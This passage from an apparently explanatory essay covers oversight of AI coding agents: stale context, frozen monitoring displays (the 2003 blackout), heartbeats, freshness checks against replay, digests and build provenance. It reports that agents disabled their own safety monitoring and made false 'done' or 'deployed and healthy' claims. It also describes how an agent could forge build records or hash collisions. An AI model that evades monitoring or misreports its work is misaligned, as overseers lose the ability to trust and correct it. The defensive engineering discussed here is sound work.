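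Over several years, the company raised the share of cache updates that were consistent within five minutes from 99.9999% to 99.99999999%, which leaves fewer than one in ten billion still wrong after five minutes. A copy that is wrong for only four minutes doesn't count against this figure, but an overseer could approve a release in that time while relying on the wrong copy. Polaris starts each check from a cancellation message, so it would probably miss a change that never produced one.

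### Stale information inside an agent

An agent works from copies as well. If a colleague edits a file after the agent has read it, the old contents remain in the agent's context, the text the harness sends to the model at each step. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) treats this as a caching problem and proposes a system called Concord to solve it.

They define a stale observation as follows. Suppose an agent reads a source R at step i and gets the result oᵢ. At a later step j, that result is stale if it is still in the context, Cⱼ, but differs from what the agent would get by reading R again:

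stale(oᵢ, j) ⇔ oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

In one example, an agent reads that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent says the order doesn't qualify.

Concord records where each tool result came from, which version the agent read and, for a file, which part. It also keeps the reverse list, from each source to every result that depends on it. Both are necessary, because news of a change starts at the source while the repair has to happen in the context. When a file changes, Concord looks up the affected results, including those held by other agents, and skips any that cover a different part of the file. It can then apply one of four repair policies:

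- read the source again and replace the old result
- leave the old result in place and add a warning
- remove the old result from what the model sees
- require the agent to read the source again before it continues

To test Concord, Liu and colleagues constructed 40 races from a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Before each run, they replaced a fact in the documents with a false one. They restored the original as soon as the agent had read the false version, which left the false fact only in the agent's context. An answer counted as a recovery if it matched the restored documents. In these tests, when a change was small, Concord corrected the context directly. When it was larger, Concord removed the old text and required the agent to read the file again.

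| Help given to the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert that a file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Required to view the exact changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered all 40 questions correctly without a race, so the errors came from the stale text. Viewing the exact changes came closest to Concord, but Concord used 46% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process.

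Because every task contained a race, the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. The prototype also detects only changes made with one editing tool, so it would miss changes that a developer saved in a normal text editor. It repairs tool results but not the summaries, plans and decisions that an agent has based on them. If the lamp shop's agent had planned its refund code around an old rule, Concord could correct the rule in the agent's context but would leave the plan unchanged.

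### A fresh view of a misinformed agent

Suppose that at 10:00 the shop's agent reads the refund policy, which allows returns within 30 days. At 10:30 a manager changes the limit to 14 days. At 11:00 the overseer opens the log screen, where data that is one second old accurately shows the agent writing the code that checks return dates. Although the overseer's view is current, the agent is still relying on the 30-day limit, and refreshing the log screen won't reveal that the limit is out of date.

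To notice the problem, the overseer would need to know which version of the policy the agent read and which version is in force now. A harness that keeps records like Concord's already has this information and could show a line such as "refund policy: read at 10:00, changed at 10:30" next to the agent's current task.

An overseer who does notice may send the agent a message that the policy has changed. In the Concord tests, such an alert helped mainly when the agent then reread the file. With GLM 5.2, the agent answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file, but in only 2 of the 8 where it saw the alert and didn't. In another 14 cases the alert came just as the agent was about to answer, and it was right in 4. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because the alert named the file without giving its new contents. Unless the agent reread the file, the old fact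 was still the only one in its context.

Giving a model the new value doesn't always solve the problem either. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations in which a value, such as a user's food preference, changed several times. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 331 of 333 wrong answers were earlier values of the same item. The model still held the new value when it gave an old one. A simple classifier applied to its internal state in those cases assigned the current value an average probability of 85%.

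Guo and colleagues trace the error to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of its context. In their simplified model, the chance that an answer copies a value equals that value's share of the attention. Suppose the current value always gets twice as much attention as each old one. With one old value in the context, the language model picks the current value two times in three. With eight old values, it does so only two times in ten.

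They also added a reminder of the current value just before the question, which raised the share of correct answers from 5% to 98% in Mistral-7B but only from 42% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, repeating an old value near the question led to many more errors, and some remained even when the text marked that value as out of date. A correction such as "the limit is 14 days, not 30" may therefore work less well than one that leaves out the 30.

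These are small models, and stronger ones handle simple updates better. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly after 256 changes to the same value. But given logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, each depending on earlier ones, GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the current state in only 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Opus hit the response length limit in nine of its failures. Both models got all 40 right when given the current state directly. The difficulty there was reconstructing the state from a long history, so an agent may do better with the current file than with a list of every change.

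An agent may fail to correct an overseer's outdated view when the overseer's request takes that view for granted. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a later remark implicitly makes an earlier one obsolete, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised 92% of such changes when asked directly whether the old fact still held, but corrected the mistake only 30% of the time when the question assumed the old fact was true. Similarly, if an overseer with an outdated view writes "since customers have 30 days, add a reminder on day 25", the agent may comply even though it has already read the new policy.

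Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that checks older entries whenever new information arrives and marks those that no longer hold. On their own benchmark, the system raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 9% to 68%. Like Concord, it deals with the old copy when the change arrives, so the model doesn't have to choose between two versions later. An overseer without such a system can tell the agent to reread the policy and revise its plan, and can then test whether the finished code accepts a return on day 20.

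## Telling a quiet agent from a frozen display

At 14:00 the lamp shop's overseer looks at the log screen. The last line, from 13:40, is "Running payment tests". The screen would look the same if the agent were still running the tests, if it had crashed, or if it had finished them and moved on but the storage service had stopped delivering entries.

A view is frozen when it has stopped receiving new readings but still displays the last ones. A working view of a quiet system can show exactly the same content, but each refresh replaces its readings with newer ones, while the readings in a frozen view keep getting older. A frozen view may stay accurate for a while, but it won't show later changes in the source.

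Freezing is especially hard to notice in a list of events, such as alarms, because people take an empty list as good news, but the list is also empty when it is broken.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, a power failure hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its beginnings to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the transmission lines. FirstEnergy's operators relied on a program called an alarm processor to warn them, by sound and on screen, when important equipment changed state or exceeded a limit. The last valid alarm came at 14:14. The program then got stuck on a single event, and new data piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had nothing to warn anyone that the alarms had failed.

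At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm processor failed. A backup server took over the program in its stuck state and failed at 14:54. Each failure triggered an automatic page to the computer support staff, who did not tell the operators. The staff finished restarting the main server at 15:08. Its diagnostics showed that every expected process was running, but the alarm processor was still stuck.

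*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the North American Electric Reliability Council's investigation, finds that the support staff didn't know about the alarm failure for at least 40 minutes. At 14:54 they still knew only that a server had gone down. According to FirstEnergy, the staff first heard that the alarms weren't working at 15:42, when an operator told them that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers".

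By then three high-voltage lines had touched overgrown trees and shut off automatically, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 16:06 another major line failed, and the outage spread far beyond Ohio within minutes.

The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), should have provided a second check. It used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the grid to calculate the grid's current condition. At about 12:15 the results stopped making sense, because the model included a line that was out of service. An analyst turned off the program's automatic runs, which happened every five minutes, and corrected the model, but went to lunch having forgotten to turn the runs back on. Nobody noticed until about 14:40. By that time another line had failed, so the model was wrong again, and MISO didn't get a good result until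 15:41. MISO's backup tool took its list of failed lines from a database that companies did not have to update in real time. NERC calculates that with current data this tool would have revealed the danger as early as 15:10.

| Group | What it saw | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's operators | No new alarms after 14:14 | The alarm processor was stuck, and three major lines failed between 15:05 and 15:41 |
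| FirstEnergy's support staff | Two failed servers, then a restart with every process running | The restart had not repaired the alarms |
| MISO | No usable estimate for most of the afternoon, and a backup tool that counted the first failed line as working | After 15:05, one more failure could overload another line |
| American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility | A brief interruption at 14:27 on a line it shared with FirstEnergy | The interruption was real |

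At 14:32, American Electric Power called FirstEnergy about the interruption. It called again at 15:19, after equipment at its end had confirmed the event. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. The operators were relying on a frozen view when they rejected a correct report. A minute later, American Electric Power also dismissed part of its own evidence as a "fluke".

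The rest of FirstEnergy's control system was still collecting valid measurements, and NERC concludes that the system's supervisory displays could have shown the operators the first line failure shortly after 15:05. But the operators would have had to search many separate screens by hand, and they had no reason to. The control room had no wall map of the grid. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. MISO had also received the signals from the switches on the failed line, but its alarm screen didn't connect them to the line. MISO staff found the 15:05 failure in a log that evening.

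NERC lists the frozen alarms and the untrimmed trees as both necessary causes of the blackout. Because the alarms had frozen, the operators lost the time they had to act. By about 15:46, when they had begun to understand the situation, their only remaining option was to cut off many customers around Cleveland and Akron, and the Task Force doubts that even this would still have worked.

### How long a silence has to last before it is suspicious

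NERC notes that the operators received no alarms for more than 90 minutes, a period in which scores of routine ones would normally have printed. The silence itself was a sign that the alarm system might have failed. If 40 routine alarms arrive at random in an ordinary 90 minutes, they average one every 2.25 minutes, and the chance of a gap of at least t minutes is e^(−t/2.25). That is 1.2% for ten minutes and about 0.1% for fifteen. Real alarms come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than this, but a simple counter could still have alerted the operators to a possible failure by about 14:30, half an hour before the first major line failed.

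The same counter would work badly for agents, because they are often silent for good reasons. TraceLab recorded some tool calls that lasted for hours. Silence is informative only if the monitored system normally sends something even when nothing is happening.

### Update times and heartbeats

The simplest remedy is to show when each figure was last read from its source. The display must use the time of that reading, because other parts of the screen can keep moving after the data stop. FirstEnergy's control room had paper charts driven by the same computers. When the servers failed, the paper kept scrolling while the pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement, and there is no sign that any operator noticed. A spinning icon in a browser can mislead in the same way.

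It also matters which computer calculates the age. If the shop's server sends the words "updated 5 seconds ago" and then crashes, those words stay on the screen. If the server instead sends the time of the reading and the overseer's browser calculates the age, the displayed age keeps growing after the crash.

Regular heartbeats from the agent's harness help more, because a separate monitor can alert the overseer when they stop. *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, a grid standard that NERC adopted in 2016, requires operators to have a monitor that notifies them when their alarm processor fails, and it gives heartbeats as an example. The monitor may be part of the same system, but a stalled alarm processor must not stall the monitor too. The standard also requires companies to show operators the quality of their data, for example by colouring or flagging figures that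 have not been updated in time.

A heartbeat is evidence only about the part of the program that sends it. FirstEnergy's restart check found every process running, including the stuck one. An agent's harness could likewise send regular heartbeats from one part of its code while another part waits forever for a reply from the model. The heartbeat is more useful if it includes the number of the last completed step and what the agent is waiting for, such as "step 212, running payment tests since 13:40". An overseer who reads this at 14:00 can judge whether 20 minutes is normal for those tests.

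The alarm also has to reach the right person by a route that still works. The people at FirstEnergy who could see the grid heard nothing, because the pages went to others. If the shop's storage service has failed, a warning sent through that service won't arrive. The overseer's own screen should therefore detect the missing heartbeats and grey out the old figures.

### Choosing a timeout

A monitor that raises an alarm after one missed heartbeat will detect crashes quickly but will also raise many false alarms. Suppose the shop's harness sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day, and the network loses 1% of them at random. If the monitor waits for k misses in a row, the expected number of false alarms per day is

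8,640 × 0.99 × 0.01^k.

The factor 0.99 is there because each run of misses begins after a heartbeat that did arrive. If the agent crashes at a random moment between two heartbeats, the monitor detects it after 10k − 5 seconds on average and 10k seconds at most.

| Misses before an alarm | Average time to detect a crash | Longest time | False alarms with one agent | False alarms with 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
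| 1 | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 86 a day | 1,700 a day |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 20 seconds | 6 a week | 17 a day |
| 3 | 25 seconds | 30 seconds | 1 in 4 months | 1 in 6 days |
| 4 | 35 seconds | 40 seconds | 1 in 32 years | 1 in 19 months |

For one agent, three misses looks like a good choice. Waiting for the third costs ten seconds and removes nearly all the false alarms.

But networks rarely lose messages one at a time. If the office connection drops for 25 seconds once a day, each break blocks two or three heartbeats, with equal probability. The three-miss rule then produces a false alarm every other day instead of every four months, while the four-miss rule still produces almost none. The shop should measure how long its ordinary interruptions last and set the timeout just above that. Sending heartbeats more often doesn't allow a shorter timeout, because the break still lasts 25 seconds.

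Such an alarm is false only as a statement about the agent, because the view was frozen for 25 seconds. The message should therefore be "no data for 30 seconds" rather than "the agent has crashed". The shop can also respond in two steps, by greying out the figures after the first miss, which disturbs nobody, and sounding an alarm after the third or fourth.

### Test events

Heartbeats would not necessarily have caught FirstEnergy's fault. Measurements were still arriving from the grid, but the program that turned abnormal measurements into alarms had failed. To check that step, someone has to feed in an abnormal event and see whether the alarm appears. NERC finds that a full test of the critical functions after the restart would have exposed the problem at 15:08. Only one of the three tree-damaged lines had failed by then, at 15:05.

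The lamp shop could add a payment test that fails on purpose every 15 minutes. The failure would travel through the test program, the harness, the storage service and the summary to the overseer's screen. If it didn't appear within a minute, a separate timer would report that the screen wasn't working. A broken display could still go unnoticed for up to 16 minutes, so test events supplement heartbeats rather than replace them.

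The test event needs a label. Without one, the agent may try to repair the failure, and the overseer may learn to ignore red lines on the screen. But if the harness filters out labelled events early, the test covers only the part of the path before the filter. The best place to remove the event is at the screen, after the check.

### When somebody might replay old data

A heartbeat gives much less assurance against deliberate deception than against accidental faults, because a person or program may be able to record an hour of normal messages and play them back. A digital signature proves who produced a message, but it doesn't prevent replay, since an old message keeps its valid signature.

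Engineers face the same problem in remote attestation, in which a computer sends a remote verifier signed evidence of its state, such as which software it is running. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes three ways to establish that such evidence is recent.

With timestamps, the sender includes the time in the signed message, and the verifier checks that this time differs from its own clock by less than a threshold. Both clocks have to be trustworthy, and the threshold has to allow for the difference between them. If the shop wants to accept all readings up to 60 seconds old and the clocks may differ by 5 seconds, it needs a threshold of 65 seconds. That threshold will also let through some readings that are 70 seconds old.

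A nonce removes the need for a shared clock. The verifier sends an unpredictable number, and the sender signs it together with the evidence. Nobody could have signed that number before the verifier generated it, so a recording from an hour ago fails the check. The verifier measures the delay on its own clock. This requires an extra exchange of messages, and the verifier must remember each nonce until the answer arrives. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes nonces as the common method in current attestation technology.

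Epoch identifiers work well with many senders. A distributor regularly sends everyone a new identifier, each sender includes the latest one in its signed evidence, and the verifier accepts only recent ones. If a new identifier comes out every minute and the verifier accepts the current and previous ones, the evidence is at most about two minutes old. The verifier doesn't need to store anything for each sender, but the distributor becomes a weak point. An attacker who can tamper with the identifiers can keep everyone in the same epoch indefinitely. An attacker who can delay them can pass off old evidence as current, and the IETF notes that detecting lost or reordered messages does not prevent such delays from being exploited.

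All three methods establish when the sender signed the message, which may be long after it obtained the values inside. Suppose the shop's screen sends a nonce at 12:00:00 and has the signed answer "0 tests failing" two seconds later. The harness took that number from a test run 40 minutes earlier. By the nonce alone the answer is two seconds old. The IETF's fuller check adds the time between reading the value and signing it:

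(time of check − time the nonce was sent) + (time of signing − time of reading) < threshold.

Here the sum is 40 minutes and 2 seconds, so the answer fails a one-minute threshold. Each bracket uses only one computer's clock. But the second bracket comes from the sender, so the verifier has to trust it.

That trust depends on who controls the sender. The IETF's design assumes that the part of a computer that signs evidence is isolated from the part the evidence describes, so the described part can't forge it. Similarly, an agent's tools should not be able to reach the signing key or the monitor's settings. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). To find out that monitoring has stopped, an overseer needs a check that the agent cannot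 change.

### Statements that expire

Software updates are a simple case of the same problem. When a computer checks for updates and gets the same list as yesterday, there may be nothing new, or an attacker may be sending the old list to hide a security fix. The Update Framework, a specification for protecting update systems, calls the second case an indefinite freeze attack.

Its defence is a small timestamp file. An automated process signs a new one frequently, even if no software has changed. The file contains an expiry time and a digest of a second file, which lists the current versions of the records describing the software. The computer checks the signature, makes sure the version number has not gone down, and compares the expiry time with the time the update began. If the file has expired, the computer rejects it and reports a possible freeze attack. An attacker can still block updates,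 but can't hide the blockage for longer than the last genuine file remains valid.

If the new file has the same version number as the one the computer already holds, the specification has the computer stop without an error before it reaches the expiry check. A program that followed the steps literally could keep accepting its last file forever, so it should also check whether that file has expired.

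The process that signs these files has to be online all the time, which makes its key easier to steal. The Update Framework limits the damage by giving that key no authority over the software, so a thief could prolong a freeze but not get a false update accepted.

The lamp shop could treat "no alarms" in the same way. Every 10 seconds, the monitoring program would sign a short statement with the number of open alarms, the time of the last successful test event and an expiry time 40 seconds later. The overseer's screen would show "no alarms" while the latest statement was unexpired and listed none, and would change to "unknown" if that statement expired before a new one arrived. The statements wouldn't reveal that a single entry was missing from the log.

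## Identifying exactly which version is on the screen

Suppose that at noon the lamp shop's agent gives up on its first attempt and starts again in a second copy of the code, while the test server keeps building the preview page from the first copy. When the overseer opens the preview at 15:00, it loads from the test server within a second, every heartbeat has arrived, and the refund form looks right, but the page shows the abandoned attempt. Checking the preview's age, expiry or heartbeats won't reveal this, because the preview is fresh and matches the copy it was built from.

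### Names that can move

The address of the preview, "/refund-preview", doesn't tell the overseer which copy of the code is behind it. Someone can point the same address at another copy without changing a letter of it. Many of the names that overseers rely on work this way. (A commit, in the table below, is a saved version of a project.)

| Name | What it stands for | What can change that |
|---|---|---|
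| A web address | Whatever the server returns | A new upload or a different server setting |
| A branch, such as "main" | The newest commit on one line of work | Every new commit |
| "latest" | The newest published version | Every publication |
| "production" | The programs now serving customers | A release, or a return to an earlier version |

Movable names, such as "main", are useful because people usually want the current version, and customers shouldn't have to learn a new address after each release. But a view that records only the name doesn't show which version it describes. For example, "Tests passed on main at 10:00" doesn't identify the code that "main" refers to at 15:00.

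Git, the program most developers use to keep versions of code, stores a branch as a pointer to one commit and moves the pointer when someone adds another commit. It also keeps what its handbook calls "bookmarks", which record where the server's branches were when Git last contacted the server. If a colleague has since changed a branch on the server, an agent that compares its work with the bookmark will see a match even though its work no longer matches the server's branch.

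*Memorix* (2026), a storage system for agents' memory files, offers both movable and fixed names. After an edit, "latest" points to the new version, while a numbered name such as "chat/excel@v2" still points to the old one. But a reader who asks for version 2 has to trust the store to return the right file. If a file's name is computed from its content, anyone who receives the file can check it by computing the name again.

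### How Git names content

Naming data by its digest is called content addressing. To store a file, Git adds a short header with the type and length before the contents and hashes both, by default with SHA-1, which produces a 40-character digest. In the handbook's example, the digest of a file containing "version 1" begins 83baae, and changing the text to "version 2" gives a digest that begins 1f7a7a. If an agent makes that edit and then undoes it, the file has its original digest again, so a digest identifies the contents but not when they were in use.

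Git stores a file's contents as a blob and its name in a tree, which lists the name and digest of each file and subfolder in one folder. Git computes the tree's digest from this list, so renaming or editing any file in the folder changes that digest. A commit holds the digest of the top-level tree, the digest of the previous commit, the author, the time and a message. Its digest therefore identifies the whole earlier history as well as the files.

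Two commits can contain identical files and still have different digests, for example because the agent reworded the commit message. Comparing the commits' trees shows whether the files are the same. If the test server builds the preview straight from the agent's folder, the page may be labeled with the last commit but also include edits the agent hasn't committed.

### Comparing a whole workspace through one value

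Git's trees are a form of Merkle tree, a structure in which a program computes each higher digest from the digests below it. The simplest version joins them in pairs. For eight files it looks like this:

```
                   H1-8*
          H1-4               H5-8*
      H1-2    H3-4       H5-6*   H7-8
     H1  H2  H3  H4     H5  H6*  H7  H8
```

The bottom row holds a digest of each file and its name. H5-6 is the digest of H5 followed by H6, and so on up to the root, H1-8. That makes 15 digests. If the agent edits file 6, the four digests marked with an asterisk change and the other 11 stay the same.

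Two computers can therefore check whether all eight files match by exchanging and comparing only their roots. If the roots differ, the computers compare the two digests below and continue down only where they find a difference. Finding one edited file this way takes 7 comparisons, one fewer than checking all eight files. With 1,024 files, it takes only 21 comparisons, and the edit changes 11 of the 2,047 digests.

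In the lamp shop, the test server would compute the root for the files behind the preview, and the release system would compute it for the files about to go live. The overseer's screen could then show "same" or "different", so nobody has to read 40 characters. Each system has to compute the root from its own files, because if the agent supplied either root, a match would show only that the agent had the right one.

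### Genuine results from the wrong version

Yang and colleagues found agents making this kind of mistake in real work. They classified 339 claims that agents admitted were false or unsupported after users challenged them. In 12 of these claims (3.5%), the agent attributed real work or a real result to the wrong version.

In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health result was genuine, but the commit listed in it was an older one. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build hadn't started. In another case, an agent wrote that its fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposal to merge one branch into another). The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the fix was on the branch but missing from the merged code.

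In a third case, which the study counts as unfinished work, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request tracked a different branch in another copy of the project, so it hadn't received the changes.

Each error would have been exposed by comparing the commit containing the fix with the commit named in the health result or with the newest commit in the pull request. The 3.5% is a share of admitted errors, so it doesn't show how often agents confuse versions. Version errors may also be underrepresented, because users have to notice an error before they can challenge it, and they have no reason to look for one when the service is healthy. Yang and colleagues left another 56 claims unclassified because the records didn't show the state of the work at the time.

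### Which code a test result covers

Test results are also easy to attach to the wrong version. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes tests that pass against a version of the project three merges old, and checks that run on an outdated copy. Jarmak's rule is that a pass for one version never counts for another, however small the difference. The record of each check should name the version tested, the version of the testing program and the environment. If the record can't show that the check ran on the intended version, the result should be "indeterminate" and the check should be run again. The lamp shop's screen would need a third colour, besides red and green, for this result.

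Applied strictly, the rule means that every edit invalidates every test result, even if the edit only corrects a spelling mistake on the contact page. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) narrows the rule by using the dependencies between parts of the code. If the shop's refund code uses its price code, a test result for refunds should expire when either changes, but not when the contact page does. *Assay* computes a Merkle digest over a part of the program and everything it depends on, and stores the digest with the claim "tests pass". The claim is stale once the digest changes.

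In scripted experiments on five public projects, this method required rechecking between 7.9% and 81.9% of claims, while a digest of the whole project required rechecking all of them. A digest of only the part named in the claim missed between 23% and 68% of the claims that needed rechecking. The wide ranges suggest that the saving depends heavily on how much a project's parts depend on one another. *Assay* finds dependencies by reading which files import which others, so if a refund test relies on a setting stored outside the code, its result will still look current after someone changes that setting.

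### Tracing a running service to its source

Customers use a finished program built from the files in Git. The program has its own digest, but nobody can tell from that digest which commit the program came from. A build record links the digest to the commit.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for such records. It uses the format of in-toto, a framework for statements about how software was produced. One of SLSA's intended uses is to let a team check that the program it runs is the one it reviewed and tested. For the lamp shop, a record might contain these fields:

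| Field | Value in the shop's record |
|---|---|
| Subject | The finished program, with a digest beginning 5c1e |
| Builder | The shop's hosted build service |
| External parameters | Repository "lamp-shop", branch "partial-refunds" |
| Resolved dependencies | The commit beginning 9b07, and digests of the packages the build downloaded |

The last two fields link a movable name to a specific commit. The request was to build whatever "partial-refunds" pointed to at the time, and SLSA recommends recording exactly which commit that was.

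The overseer's software traces the running payment service back to a commit. It first asks the hosting service for the digest of the program that the running process was started from. It can't rely on the files on disk, because they may hold a new version while the old process keeps running, as in the "deployed and healthy" case. It then finds the build record for that digest, verifies the signature, and checks that the signer is allowed to sign for that builder. Finally, it compares the commit in the record with the one the overseer reviewed.

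How much the record proves depends on how hard it is to forge. At SLSA *Build* level 1, a record only has to exist. That is enough to catch honest mistakes, such as building from a commit that isn't in the shared repository, but the record is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted service generates and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key away from the build steps. Otherwise, an agent that can edit the build script could use the key to sign a false record.

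Even at level 3, the list of dependencies is only "best effort", so a package that the build script downloaded may be missing from it. The overseer also has to trust the builder. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the company's build system and inserted malicious code during each build, while the source stayed clean. Even a sound record does not show whether the program does its job, and *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating any such record as automatic proof that software meets its requirements or is safe.

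### Rebuilding the program to check the record

The shop can rely less on the builder by repeating its work. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the finished files. If the shop builds commit 9b07 on a second, separate system and gets the digest 5c1e again, an intruder would have had to alter both systems in the same way to tamper with the build undetected. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* reserves the term "verified" for builds that someone has independently reproduced, since reproducibility offers protection only when someone actually repeats the build.

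In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, must ship reproducible packages. Debian's software now holds back new packages that it can't reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Exact matches are less dependable elsewhere. *Nix* (2026), a review of a system designed for repeatable builds, cites a study of more than 700,000 packages from 2017 to 2023, in which 69% to 91% were reproducible, with the share tending to rise over time. The most common cause of failure that the study identified was that some programs write the build time into the finished file.

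The shop's preview probably runs in a container, a bundle of a program and the system files it needs. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) reports on 1,096 container images rebuilt from their recipes. Only 4 matched the originals file for file, 70 had the same packages in the same versions, and 573 had the same packages if version numbers are ignored. Rebuilds can differ partly because a recipe may name a package without a version, so the build installs whichever version is current that day.

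If the shop builds one container for the preview and another for production, their digests will probably differ even though both come from the same commit. The overseer could learn little from a mismatch, because innocent causes are so common. The shop should build one container, preview it, and then put that same container into production. The digests then have to match exactly, and any difference is worth investigating.

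### Same program, different behaviour

Suppose the shop does this, and the preview and the live service both run the program with digest 5c1e, whose build record leads to the commit the overseer reviewed. The overseer returns one lamp out of three in the preview and sees the right refund. But on the first day after release, the live service refunds too much to every customer who used a discount code.

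The program is the same in both places, but the preview's settings turn discount codes off, and none of its test orders includes one. The digest doesn't cover the settings, the test orders, or the card company's service, which may handle test payments differently from real ones.

The shop can include settings in the comparison by computing a digest for each one and listing those that differ, for example "3 settings differ: database address, payment key, discount codes". An overseer who reads this list can see that the preview hasn't tested refunds with discounts. A single digest of all the settings would always differ, because the preview must not use the real payment key or the customers' database, so overseers would soon ignore it.

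*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) applies the same idea to test results, tying each one to digests of its inputs, the policy in force and the setting the software runs in. It also points out that if someone omits a dependency, a decision can rest on a result for a different computation. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) includes digests of policy documents in its example records of agents' work. With such a record, the shop could tell whether the agent had worked from the refund policy with the 30-day limit or the 14-day limit.

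### What a matching digest leaves open

Even if the preview and the release candidate have the same digest, both may be out of date. To find the current version, the overseer's software has to look up which digest a movable name such as "production" points to, and show the result with the time of the lookup, for example "production: 5c1e, read at 14:59:58". The digest identifies the program, and the time lets the overseer judge whether "production" may have moved to another version since.

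In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a control system that accepts an agent's report only if the report concerns the exact code the agent was asked to produce. The system keeps separate digests for the code, the report and each file of evidence, so that a report on the right code can't include test output from another version. Zhao and colleagues stress that even a complete set of matches doesn't prove that the code fixes the problem.

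Strict matching can also stop legitimate work. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, an ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20 tasks, an agent with an independent reviewer solved 11 of 19, and LoopSkill solved 7 of 19. None of the LoopSkill runs reached the system's own final sign-off. The trial was small, the researchers cut it short after seeing interim results, and LoopSkill checks much more than versions, so the digests alone may not be the cause. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should take over the mechanical steps the language model had to perform.

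A match is also only as reliable as the hash function. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. This type of attack requires the attacker to prepare both files, which an agent can do if it writes both the version on the screen and the version that goes live. Git has protections against the known attacks, and its developers plan to make the stronger SHA-256 the default in version 3.0. That version had no release date as of September 2026, according to DeployHQ, which sells deployment software.

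A mismatch can be misleading as well. These two settings mean the same thing to a program that reads them:

```
{"limit": 14, "unit": "days"}
{"unit": "days", "limit": 14}
```

Their digests differ because the characters are in a different order. The usual remedy is to convert data to a standard form first, for instance by sorting the entries and making the spacing uniform. *Kettle* (2026), a system for signed build records, does this before it computes a record's digest and places the digest in a report signed by the computer's hardware. When comparing finished packages, software can ignore harmless differences such as build times, which cause most mismatches among Python packages, according to research cited in *No Snake Oil* (2026). But every such rule also hides some changes. If the shop's software ignored all dates, it would miss a change to the day a discount code expires.

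A live database is harder still, because it has no single natural digest. Two machines can store the same orders in different sequences, and customers keep adding orders while a program reads them. The shop could take a snapshot of its orders at one moment, sort them by order number and compute a digest of the result. That digest would exactly identify the test data behind a preview. A digest of the live orders would be out of date after the next sale, so a more practical label for them is the number of the last change included, such as "orders up to change 88,412". The overseer can't recompute that number from the data, as they could a digest, so they have to trust the database that assigned it.

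## Who wrote the account of the work

Suppose the lamp shop's agent wrote "all tests pass" in a status report a minute ago, about the exact code that is due to go live. The claim is current, but the agent could have written it without running any tests. To judge how far to trust it, the overseer needs its provenance, the record of which sources, processes and writers produced it.

### The PROV model

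*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), is a general model for such records. It describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a test result. An activity, such as a test run, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent's actions. People, organisations and running programs can all be agents, so the shop's employee and its test program both qualify.

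These relations connect them:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity |
| wasDerivedFrom | Someone or something made one entity out of another, or updated it |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent is responsible for an entity |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity |
| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent acted for another, which keeps some of the responsibility |

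Suppose the shop's agent ran all 240 payment tests at 14:00, and the discount test failed. The agent changed the refund code, ran only the 12 tests for the refund page at 14:10, and wrote its report at 14:12. In W3C's notation, the provenance of "all tests pass" looks like this:

```
wasAttributedTo(sentence, coding-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(coding-agent, employee)
wasGeneratedBy(sentence, report-writing)
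used(report-writing, output-1400)
used(report-writing, output-1410)
wasGeneratedBy(output-1410, test-run-1410)
wasAssociatedWith(test-run-1410, test-program)
used(test-run-1410, refund-code-v2)
used(test-run-1410, refund-page-tests)
```

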